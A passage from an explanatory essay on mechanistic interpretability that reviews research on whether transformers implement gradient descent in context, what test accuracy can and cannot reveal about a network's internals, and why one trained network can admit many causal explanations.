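For two layers that share their weights, GD++ matched the trained network's outputs and, after rescaling, its weights. For five layers with separate weights, GD++ matched the outputs only when each layer had its own η and γ, and averaging the weights usually raised the loss. The evidence therefore gets weaker with depth, partly because a method with ten adjustable numbers is easier to fit than one with a single learning rate.

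In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) later derived the same update from trained weights. They trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They grouped similar weights, dropped the small ones and found that about three numbers per layer were enough to describe the rest. The rule they derived closely reproduced the network's values after every layer, with an average squared difference below 0.0006. When the missing block is a single number, the rule is the same as GD++.

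Lutz and colleagues object to the term "gradient descent" because gradient descent changes a model's parameters, whereas a transformer only transforms data. They compare part of the rule to Newton–Schulz iteration, a classical way to invert a matrix. Both groups agree on what the weights do, so the disagreement is about what to call the algorithm.

### Which known method do the predictions resemble?

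In the other 2022 study, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues use full transformers, with softmax and feed-forward layers. They give constructions for gradient descent and ridge regression, then ask which familiar method trained transformers resemble.

Different methods can give quite different answers when there are few examples. Least squares picks the rule with the smallest total squared error, and ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights. For (1, 3) and (2, 6), the ridge slope is 15/(5 + λ):

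| Method | Slope | Prediction for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One step of gradient descent, η = 0.2 | 1.5 | **6** |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 2.5 | **10** |
| Least squares | 3 | **12** |

Akyürek and colleagues found that a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares when each example had eight input numbers and no noise. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many rules fit perfectly and least squares conventionally takes the one with the smallest weights. When they added noise, the transformer best matched ridge regression with the penalty that minimises the expected error.

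The best match also depended on depth. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, but the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

These results compare outputs, so they are stronger evidence of what answer the transformer reaches than of how it reaches it. Many small steps of gradient descent from zero lead to the same smallest-weight solution as solving the equations directly. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained probes, which are small networks trained to recover a quantity from another network's hidden values. The probes could recover Σ xᵢyᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This order makes sense, but gradient descent and ridge regression both use Σ xᵢyᵢ, so we can't tell from its presence which one the transformer uses.

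Other results suggest that the transformers differ from the constructions. Nonlinear probes worked best on the transformers, whereas a linear probe could read these quantities from the constructions. The transformers also came close to ridge regression with fewer hidden values than the ridge construction seems to need, and Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training finds a more efficient way to use those values.

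### The objection from real language models

All of these transformers were trained on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that both the hand-built weights and the training are unlike those of real language models. A language model learns to predict text, and its ability to learn from examples emerges without training on regression. They also report that in-context learning in pretrained models behaves differently from gradient descent.

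Unlike a typical language model, von Oswald and colleagues' main construction has no softmax, and most of its weights are zero. It puts each input in the same token as its output, whereas a prompt usually spreads them over several tokens. It also adds up the examples' contributions, so their order cannot affect the answer. A language model whose answer depends on the order of the examples is therefore not following the construction exactly.

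*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) questions an earlier comparison between language models and gradient descent. In ordinary gradient descent, the error passes back from the output, so the change to an early layer depends on later ones, but a transformer reading a prompt computes its early layers first. A variant of gradient descent that respects this order scored higher on one measure of similarity to the language model in most layers, and its updates had little in common with those of ordinary gradient descent. A moderate resemblance to gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that a language model performs it.

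Nobody appears to have replied directly to Shen and colleagues, but von Oswald and colleagues had already answered them in part. They had said they expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. They had also trained a two-layer network on inputs and outputs in separate tokens. Its first layer seemed to learn to copy each output next to its input, and the network then matched one step of gradient descent. This removes one unrealistic assumption, though the network was still trained on regression.

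### What softmax attention computes

Restoring the softmax made the match worse. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a layer with one softmax head could not do as well as one step of gradient descent. For a small attention score s, eˢ is approximately 1 + s, whereas linear attention uses only s. A second head can subtract the constant 1, and the weights of trained two-head layers roughly did this. These layers came much closer to gradient descent but still fell slightly short.

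Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, instead look for a form of gradient descent that suits softmax. The task is to classify points on a sphere from labelled examples. They use kernel gradient descent, which relies on the points only through their similarity to each other. After one step from zero, the score for each class is proportional to the total similarity between its examples and the query.

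Softmax attention does almost the same thing, but it divides by the total similarity to all the examples. If the similarities add up to 8 for class A and 2 for class B, attention turns these into 0.8 and 0.2. If the query then moves away so that every similarity halves, the kernel scores halve too, but attention still gives 0.8 and 0.2. Dragutinović and colleagues describe this as a learning rate that adapts to the context.

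A proof by construction shows that a softmax layer can do this, and trained layers are reported to match the construction in their losses, predicted probabilities and sensitivities. The match is in outputs, on a more realistic architecture and task.

"Gradient descent" may not be the most informative description of what the trained network does. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one step of gradient descent from zero weights is equivalent to kernel smoothing, a method from the 1960s that predicts from nearby examples, weighted by similarity. They think this view is too limited for deeper networks, which can take several steps. But a single softmax attention layer computes a weighted average whatever its weights are, so training only has to find a useful measure of similarity, which is a smaller achievement than discovering gradient descent.

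### Learning a different algorithm from the one taught

Some recent work proves what training will produce under restricted conditions. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study a softmax layer that must output the weights of a classifier. They train it to imitate one step of plain gradient descent and prove that it learns normalized gradient descent instead.

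The reason is easiest to see with one weight θ and two examples. Let z be an example's input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so that θ classifies the example correctly when θz is positive. The loss is the average of e^(−θz), and normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by this loss. If z is 1 for one example and 2 for the other, the steps, before multiplying by the learning rate, are:

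| θ | Plain step | Normalized step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| 2 | 0.086 | **1.12** |

Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the classifier improves, while the normalized version keeps moving. The normalized step is an average of the z values weighted by e^(−θz), which softmax attention can compute. Because softmax weights add up to 1, the layer cannot easily reproduce its teacher's shrinking steps.

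Zhang and Cao also show by construction that a stack of such layers can take one normalized step per layer. The proof about training is the stronger result here because it identifies which of the possible algorithms the layer will learn, and that algorithm differs from the one the layer was taught.

Training can also lead a model to a faster method than the one it first learned to imitate. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026), a linear attention model produces successive estimates of a regression rule. It is trained first to imitate gradient descent and then on the correct rules. Cai and Cao prove that it ends up close to the heavy-ball method, which speeds up gradient descent by adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one. The proof assumes specially chosen starting weights and one block of weights fixed at zero throughout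 training.

Neither proof resolves the objection about language models, which are not trained to reproduce the output of gradient descent. The proofs do show that a network may not learn an algorithm even when it is trained to reproduce that algorithm's output.

### Extracting algorithms from pretrained models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested 12 pretrained language models, without further training, on predicting the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer cannot see, and each state produces symbols with its own probabilities.

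The language models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer. Dai and colleagues compared these predictions with those of several known methods across 75 systems. Linear n-gram methods add up separate contributions from the last few symbols, and gradient descent is one way to fit them. Nonlinear n-gram methods also use combinations of symbols. Spectral methods use the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples to keep track of the hidden state. Each type of method matched the language models' outputs in some settings but not all.

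Dai and colleagues then proved by construction that a transformer can implement all three, which makes each a how-possibly explanation.

The only weights examined were those of a small one-layer transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model. Its attention focused on recent symbols, and its output weights were almost the same as those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This is good evidence about the small network, but that network could learn the Markov model's probabilities during training, whereas a language model has to infer them from the prompt.

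For the language models, Dai and colleagues looked for signals of each method in the hidden values and intervened on them. Some of the signals affected the predictions, and which ones mattered depended on the type of hidden Markov model. This suggests that a language model may not use a single algorithm to learn from examples, even within a narrow family of tasks. They also found that early layers could contain information about an algorithm that later layers did not use. The same might be true of the least-squares weights that Akyürek and colleagues recovered with probes, since they did not test whether changing those values changed the prediction.

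## What accuracy can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about in-context learning comes from comparing outputs, and accuracy is the simplest such comparison. A high score supports several firm conclusions about a trained network, but it rarely shows how the network gets its answers.

### What a high score establishes

A network that gives the right answers must carry the information those answers depend on. In an adder that gets every sum right, for example, the last hidden layer cannot hold the same values for 5 + 4 as for 5 + 5, because the output layer would then give the same answer to both. The network may lose other information, as the sum network for XOR does not preserve which input was 1.

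A high score proves that the architecture has weights that can do the task on inputs like those tested. A hand-built network can prove this too, but a high score also proves that training found such weights.

A test score puts an upper limit on the error rate. A network that is wrong on a share *p* of inputs gets all *N* independent random tests right with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 10,000 tests, this probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. So if a network makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%. The limit is roughly 3/*N*, so ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million tests.

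Accuracy also limits how often two networks can give different outputs. If each is wrong on at most 0.03% of inputs, they disagree on at most 0.06%.

The limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution, and only if nobody used the tests to choose the network. Someone who trains many networks and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs (further training on a narrower task) for each of two sizes of the language model BERT. For the smaller size, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rates was only 0.21 points. The best 15% of runs on one test set were only 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger size, the two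 standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation between runs came from differences in their true error rates.

### A fault that random tests miss

An error rate well below 0.03% can still come from a systematic fault. For example, an adder for ten-digit numbers might fail only when a carry has to pass through six or more consecutive digit pairs that each sum to 9.

If every digit is equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 10 or more, so a pair generates a carry with probability 0.45. Ten of the 100 pairs sum to 9, so a pair passes on a carry that reaches it with probability 0.1. The carry can start in any of the four lowest places, since a higher start would leave fewer than six places to its left. These four cases cannot overlap, because a pair that sums to 9 does not generate a carry itself. The adder's error rate is therefore

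4 × 0.45 × 0.1⁶ = 0.0000018,

or 1.8 in a million. It gets 10,000 random sums right about 98% of the time. Even a million random sums would miss the fault about one time in six.

Two chosen sums can expose the fault. In 555,555 + 444,445, the carry from the last pair of digits passes through five more pairs, and the adder correctly returns 1,000,000. In 5,555,555 + 4,444,445, the carry passes through six pairs, and the adder fails. Someone who did not know where the fault began could find out with ten sums, one for each number of pairs the carry passes through, from zero to nine. AdderBoard's ten chosen cases serve a similar purpose.

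To choose these sums, a tester has to suspect that carries are the problem. If the adder instead failed on one arbitrary pair of numbers, knowing arithmetic would not help the tester guess which pair to try.

Trained adders do make mistakes with long carries. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, and its overall loss was low. They studied its attention patterns and ablated its heads, and concluded that it computes a typical digit of the answer from the digit pair in that place and the two pairs to the right. It therefore can't account for a carry that starts further away. The network could add 45 and 55, where the carry passes through one pair that sums to 9, but it was unreliable on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two such pairs.

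By the same calculation, a carry has to pass through two or more such pairs in 1.35% of random five-digit sums. A network could fail on all of these sums and still be nearly 99% accurate. Quirke and Barez report that their analysis predicted the failure and that experiments then confirmed it, so in this case looking inside the network helped show which inputs to test.

### Equal scores, different rules

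We can list the hard cases in addition more easily than those in language, where an ordinary test set may contain few examples that distinguish a good rule from a shortcut.

The best-known demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same weights, apart from a small classifier added on top, and saw the same examples in different orders. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples.

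McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentences that test for particular shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This works for "The authors were supported by the tourists", which implies "The tourists supported the authors", but not for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS includes examples of both kinds, so a model that relies on the shortcut will do very well on the first and very badly on the second.

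When the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Across all the examples where this shortcut fails, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copies had not learned the grammar well. The copies seem to have relied on the shortcut to different degrees, but this made almost no difference to their ordinary scores.

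*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that another team later sorted the copies by whether one copy's weights could be gradually changed into another's without a large rise in loss along the way. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the copies by their answers on the word-overlap sentences. The diagnostic sentences had therefore revealed a difference in the trained weights that the ordinary test had not detected.

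*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. Training is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Which model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the training examples.

### Legal turns and the map of Manhattan

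Some tests are so easy that a network can pass them even if it has learned almost nothing. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random and ignores the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

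They found a similar problem with transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gives a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of directions such as north or south-west, and the network predicts the next direction. They trained networks on shortest paths, on shortest paths over a map with slightly altered distances, and on random walks. For all three, the network's top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. When the network trained on shortest paths generated routes between new pairs of points, 97% of them were the shortest possible.

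Vafa and colleagues then tested the networks more strictly. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after both. They called their measure of this "compression", and a perfect network would score 1. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

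The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, but its compression score was still only 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They also added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the street map.

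In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same random-walk network and found a mostly accurate map. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection, then tested whether the network used these patterns to choose its turns. In 200 cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of these cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the replacement, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used patterns for random intersections.

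They took similar measurements in the other two networks. The table shows what share of intersections they could identify from a network's activity at least 90% of the time, and how often they could tell from that activity which intersection a legal move would lead to.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Intersections identified | Next intersection recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
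| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

All three networks almost always chose a legal turn, but only one had a good map, so how often a network chooses legal turns is very little evidence of whether it has learned the streets. The evidence from inside the two networks trained on shortest paths supports Vafa and colleagues.

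Beckmann and colleagues attribute the random-walk network's failures to it losing track of the current intersection. The network stores the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in superposition, so they overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. When the researchers strengthened the right pattern after every move, the share of rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

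The compression test compares pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. In all 146 pairs examined, the network identified that intersection correctly after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. A low compression score therefore does not show that the network mistook one place for two. But strengthening the right pattern still left compression well below 1, so the repair fixed only part of the problem.

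Beckmann and colleagues also found a reason why legal turns are such an insensitive test. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so when the network confuses two intersections, its next turn is often still legal. It can then recover its position from its record of earlier positions, and the mistake doesn't lower its score.

### Predicting orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a sequel by Vafa and other researchers, uses a different kind of test to find out whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newtonian mechanics. Kepler could describe how planets move before Newton explained the motion by a force, so a network might also predict orbits well without representing forces. The researchers trained such a network a little further on a related task and looked at how it extended what it had learned to new cases. If it had learned Newtonian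 mechanics, it should have favoured answers that fit Newton's forces, but it did not.

This is good evidence that a network can predict orbits accurately without Newton's laws. It is less direct evidence about how the original network worked, because the test depends on what the network learns easily from a few new examples. A network could represent a force in a form that is not easily used in further training. The random-walk network similarly had a map that it did not always use well.

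The same researchers found that networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves. This alone doesn't show that a network lacks a model of the board. The taxi network groups intersections in the same way, and Beckmann and colleagues found that it can still distinguish them.

### From a perfect score to the weights

In all these cases, a harder test revealed something that the first test had missed. If a network has few enough possible inputs, one can test them all, and no harder test remains. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studies networks of this kind. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

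Each hidden unit's output can also be drawn as a picture, which shows what that unit contributes. The evolved and trained networks produced the same images, but the evolved ones were mostly well organised inside and the trained ones were disorderly. The researchers call this disorder a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network splits up information that belongs together, and "entangled" means that functions that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce such networks in general, but a comparison on a few pictures cannot establish this. The comparison does show, as the XOR networks did, that networks can score perfectly on every input and still work differently inside.

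Some researchers nevertheless draw conclusions about trained weights from accuracy. Coppola (2026) proves in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* that for any Turing machine, some set of transformer weights carries out its steps. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that follows a list of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Coppola then trained small transformers, with about 4,000 parameters each, to predict single steps of five such machines, including one that adds 1 to a binary number and one that flips every bit. All five transformers reached 100% accuracy on examples held back from training.

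Coppola takes this result to confirm that the constructed weights are "what gradient descent finds", but the paper reports no comparison between the constructed weights and the trained ones. The score supports the narrower conclusion that training this architecture on these machines can produce weights that predict single steps correctly.

A Turing machine's next step depends only on its current state and the symbol it is reading. A network that always predicts the step correctly must therefore carry enough information about both to its output to determine that step. In the constructed network, attention finds the symbol by matching position numbers, and the feed-forward layer applies the rules using units that act as logic gates. A trained network might locate the symbol in another way, or spread the rules over several overlapping units, and still score 100%.

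Coppola makes a similar claim about belief propagation, a method for combining uncertain evidence by passing probabilities between connected statements. In this case, there is also a theorem that could justify inferring weights from outputs. It states that if a transformer with sigmoid units gives the exact probabilities for every input, it must have the constructed weights. This can be true only up to rescalings that don't change the outputs.

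The trained network does not meet the theorem's conditions. It used ReLU units, its answers were off by about 0.00075 on average, and it was tested on 2,000 held-out examples. A network can give nearly correct probabilities on a sample of inputs without having weights close to the theorem's. Coppola accepts that the ReLU network's internal values need not match those in the proof ("Compatibility is not identity") but still concludes that the experiment confirms the mechanism.

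The paper also predicts patterns in trained weights, such as query and key matrices that each pick out a single number from a token, and calls these predictions falsifiable. It does not check them. Von Oswald and colleagues did make this kind of check for their linear attention layer.

### What well-chosen tests can rule out

Behavioural tests are still useful for studying algorithms. An algorithm often produces a particular pattern of mistakes, and if the network makes different ones, we can reject that algorithm as an explanation of the network.

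*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested transformers on adding longer numbers than they saw in training. It found that nearly all the mistakes on 20-digit sums came from sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. Most wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, usually among the first two. A general breakdown on long inputs would have affected sums with few carries as well.

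In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) designed a more precise test for language models that write their answers one digit at a time from the left. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether a carry arrives from the right, so a model must predict the carry before writing that digit. They proposed that the models do this using only the next digit pair. If that pair sums to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if it sums to 10 or more, there is one. If it sums to 9, as 4 and 5 do here, the carry depends on pairs further to the right, so the model has to guess.

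They wrote 100 sums for each of five cases:

| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Carry into the hundreds | Looking one pair ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | No | **Enough** |
| 236 + 125 | 5 | No | **Enough** |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | Yes | **Enough** |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Yes | **Must guess** |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | No | **Must guess** |

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did well on the first digit in the first three cases and struggled in the last two. A model that ignored carries would fail on sums like 252 + 163, and one that worked out every carry would have no special trouble with a 9, so the results count against both explanations. The last case is the most informative because it contains no carries, so a general weakness with carrying cannot explain the mistakes there.

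Baeumel and colleagues' numerical prediction is less convincing. They calculated that looking one pair ahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which is close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common and occurs for one pair in ten. A model that guessed whenever the sum was 9 would be right about 95% of the time. Three of the four measured figures were above 97%, which suggests that the models got well over half of those cases right. The models may therefore have some information about the last digits, even if they don't use it reliably.

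Baeumel and colleagues also probed the models' internal states. While a model was writing the first digit of an answer, the probes could recover the last digit less than 24% of the time. This supports the idea that the models have little information about the last digit at that point, but it does not show how they calculate the digits they write.

The error pattern leaves that open too. A model could look one pair ahead by using a memorised table of digit pairs or by estimating the rough size of the sum, and either method would be error-prone with a 9. More tests might find an input on which two such methods differ. Researchers can also compare more than the final answer. Zhong and colleagues used the scores behind correct answers to tell Pizza networks from Clock networks. But if two networks give identical outputs on every input, as He and colleagues' pair did, only evidence from inside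 the networks can distinguish them.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers to add, subtract or do both, with extra examples of long carries and other hard cases. They tested each network on a million questions, and 29 made fewer than ten mistakes. This is strong evidence that those 29 do not share the earlier one-layer network's trouble with carries. But the test would not rule out the adder that fails after six pairs, because that adder would make only about two mistakes in a million random ten-digit sums.

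Quirke and colleagues therefore also examined the networks' internal steps. In all 27 accurate networks that could add, they found parts that classify each digit pair as producing a carry, not producing one, or undecided because it sums to 9. Other parts resolve the undecided pairs using the pairs to their right. In 555 + 448, for example, the first two pairs each sum to 9, and both produce a carry because the last pair, 5 + 8, does.

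The search covered only parts that fit this algorithm, so it could have missed others. But one five-digit adder retained 94% of its original accuracy when reduced to the identified parts, and none when reduced to the same number of random parts. Interventions on four of the networks also confirmed how the carry works. The attention heads that performed each step varied across networks, and some networks also computed a carry signal that the algorithm does not need.

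## Can one trained network have several correct explanations?

Quirke and colleagues searched their adders for the parts of one algorithm and found them, but they might also have found the parts of a different algorithm if they had looked. This is a problem for anyone who wants the trained weights explained and objects to a hand-built network because the trained one may use a different algorithm. If several algorithms fit the trained weights equally well, it is unclear which one the hand-built network has failed to match.

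### Every reading of a small XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every explanation of certain kinds. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it for explanations in the two ways researchers usually do.

In the first search, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible part of the network with all other units and connections removed, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if one range of the unit's values could stand for 0 and another for 1, consistently with the gates feeding into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

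In the sum network from the XOR example, the first hidden unit can be read in two ways. It takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If 1 and 2 both count as "true", the unit is an OR gate, and if only 2 does, it is an AND gate. The AND reading fails in this network because the other hidden unit is also an AND gate, and two copies of AND don't provide enough information to compute XOR. In a network with more units, another unit may supply the missing information, so more readings can be correct.

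In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They counted 56 logical formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tried two of them. For each, they used interchange interventions to test every way of assigning the algorithm's steps to groups of units. Both algorithms had assignments that passed every intervention, 159 in total.

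In networks trained on a single logic gate, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of fits from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one fit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, though only up to four gates. This is some reason to hope that large networks, which perform many tasks, have fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

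### Do the explanations contradict each other?

These counts include explanations that always lead to the same predictions about the network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, even if their predictions match.

*Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post about their work, gives the example of a network with three hidden units, each practically 0 or 1. Unit h₁ copies the first input, h₂ copies the second, and h₃ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is more than ½. Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, explain this network. Alice reads h₁ − h₃ as "the first input but not the second", h₂ − h₃ as "the second but not the first", and the output unit as an OR gate. Bob reads 1 − h₃ as "not both", h₁ + h₂ − h₃ as "at least one", and the output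 unit as an AND gate.

| Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice | Bob | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 OR 0 | 1 AND 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 OR 1 | 1 AND 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 OR 0 | 1 AND 1 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 OR 0 | 0 AND 1 | **0** |

The two students, Alice and Bob, describe the same steps in two ways. Alice treats the output unit as an OR gate, adding her two signals and checking whether the total is above ½, while Bob treats it as an AND gate and checks whether his total is above 1½. Bob's total is always exactly 1 more than Alice's, so the two checks always agree. Both sums also predict the output correctly if we set the hidden units to 0 or 1 ourselves, in any of the eight possible combinations. According to *Paper Spotlight*, both students are right but their explanations are inconsistent, because the output unit cannot be both an OR gate and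 an AND gate. The inconsistency is only in the names, so we can use whichever description is more convenient.

Some explanations do conflict. Suppose a network averages the sum network and the difference network,

½ [ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)] + ½ [ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)],

and any output above ¼ counts as 1. If we remove either half, the other half still gets all four answers right. Someone searching for circuits would therefore find one that adds and corrects, and another that compares.

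Each circuit correctly describes half the network, and a correct explanation of the whole network must include both. We can test this by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing the values in the adding half with those from (1, 1). If the network worked only by adding and correcting, the answer would change to 0. But the comparing half still contributes ½, so the answer stays at 1. The matching swap in the comparing half shows that the network doesn't work only by comparing either.

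The 85 circuits are therefore weak evidence of rival explanations, since many of them may be overlapping parts of one redundant computation. The 159 fits are stronger evidence because they passed the swaps. But if two explanations correctly predict every swap they cover, they can disagree only about interventions that at least one of them does not cover. For example, one might treat a unit as irrelevant while the other assigns it a function, and changing that unit alone would show which is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. They do not report how many of the 159 fits would meet this requirement.

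### Matching any algorithm to any network

The 159 fits assigned each step of an algorithm to whole units. Researchers often allow more freedom, because a network can spread one variable across many units. They use an alignment map to rewrite a layer's values in new coordinates, swap some coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation. But causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, doesn't require the map to be linear.

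Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any network that does a task will match any algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends, as with text.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same hidden values.
- At every layer, some hidden values lead to each possible answer.
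- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network always does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption, which may look the most doubtful, almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.

The network that adds three digits, x, y and z, illustrates the proof. Suppose a hidden layer keeps all 1,000 inputs distinct, and the network actually adds x and y first. We want to make it appear to add y and z first.

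1. Give each input a code, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3), and let the map write this code into every new coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so we can work out y + z from it, or anything else.
2. Call the first coordinate "y + z" and leave the second unused. The input (1, 2, 3) has the coordinates 123 and 123. Swapping the first coordinate with its value on (4, 5, 9) gives 459 and 123.
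3. No ordinary input produces this mismatched pair, so we are free to decide which hidden values it converts back to. The pair still identifies both inputs, so we know what the proposed algorithm would return, which is (5 + 9) + 1 = 15.
4. Choose hidden values that no input produces and that the rest of the network turns into 15.

The network now passes this swap, and we can do the same for every other pair of inputs. To make it appear to add x and y first, we would choose hidden values that lead to 12. We never run out of hidden values, because the possible swaps can be listed one by one, while each answer has a continuous range of hidden values. For an algorithm with steps in several layers, the proof repeats the procedure one layer at a time.

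We can't learn the order in which the network adds from this match, because we put the algorithm into the map ourselves. Sutter and colleagues call a map like this an extreme form of overfitting.

### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

The proof shows that such maps exist, but they might be too complicated for anyone to find. To check, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to act as maps. In one test, the task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. If a story introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other one.

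They looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The trained map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network does the task correctly. If the map is powerful enough, even a perfect score is not evidence that the network has learned the algorithm.

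When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on new names, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The map for the untrained network had probably learned facts about particular names. Testing on new names can therefore show that a network has learned nothing, but it may not show which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

In a second task, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made them. With nonlinear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer indicated where the comparisons were made.

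However, no trained map scored much above 50% on one proposed algorithm, which started by copying the first item, except when a nonlinear map was trained on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million. That map could exceed 99%, but only on the examples used to train it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

### Restricting the map

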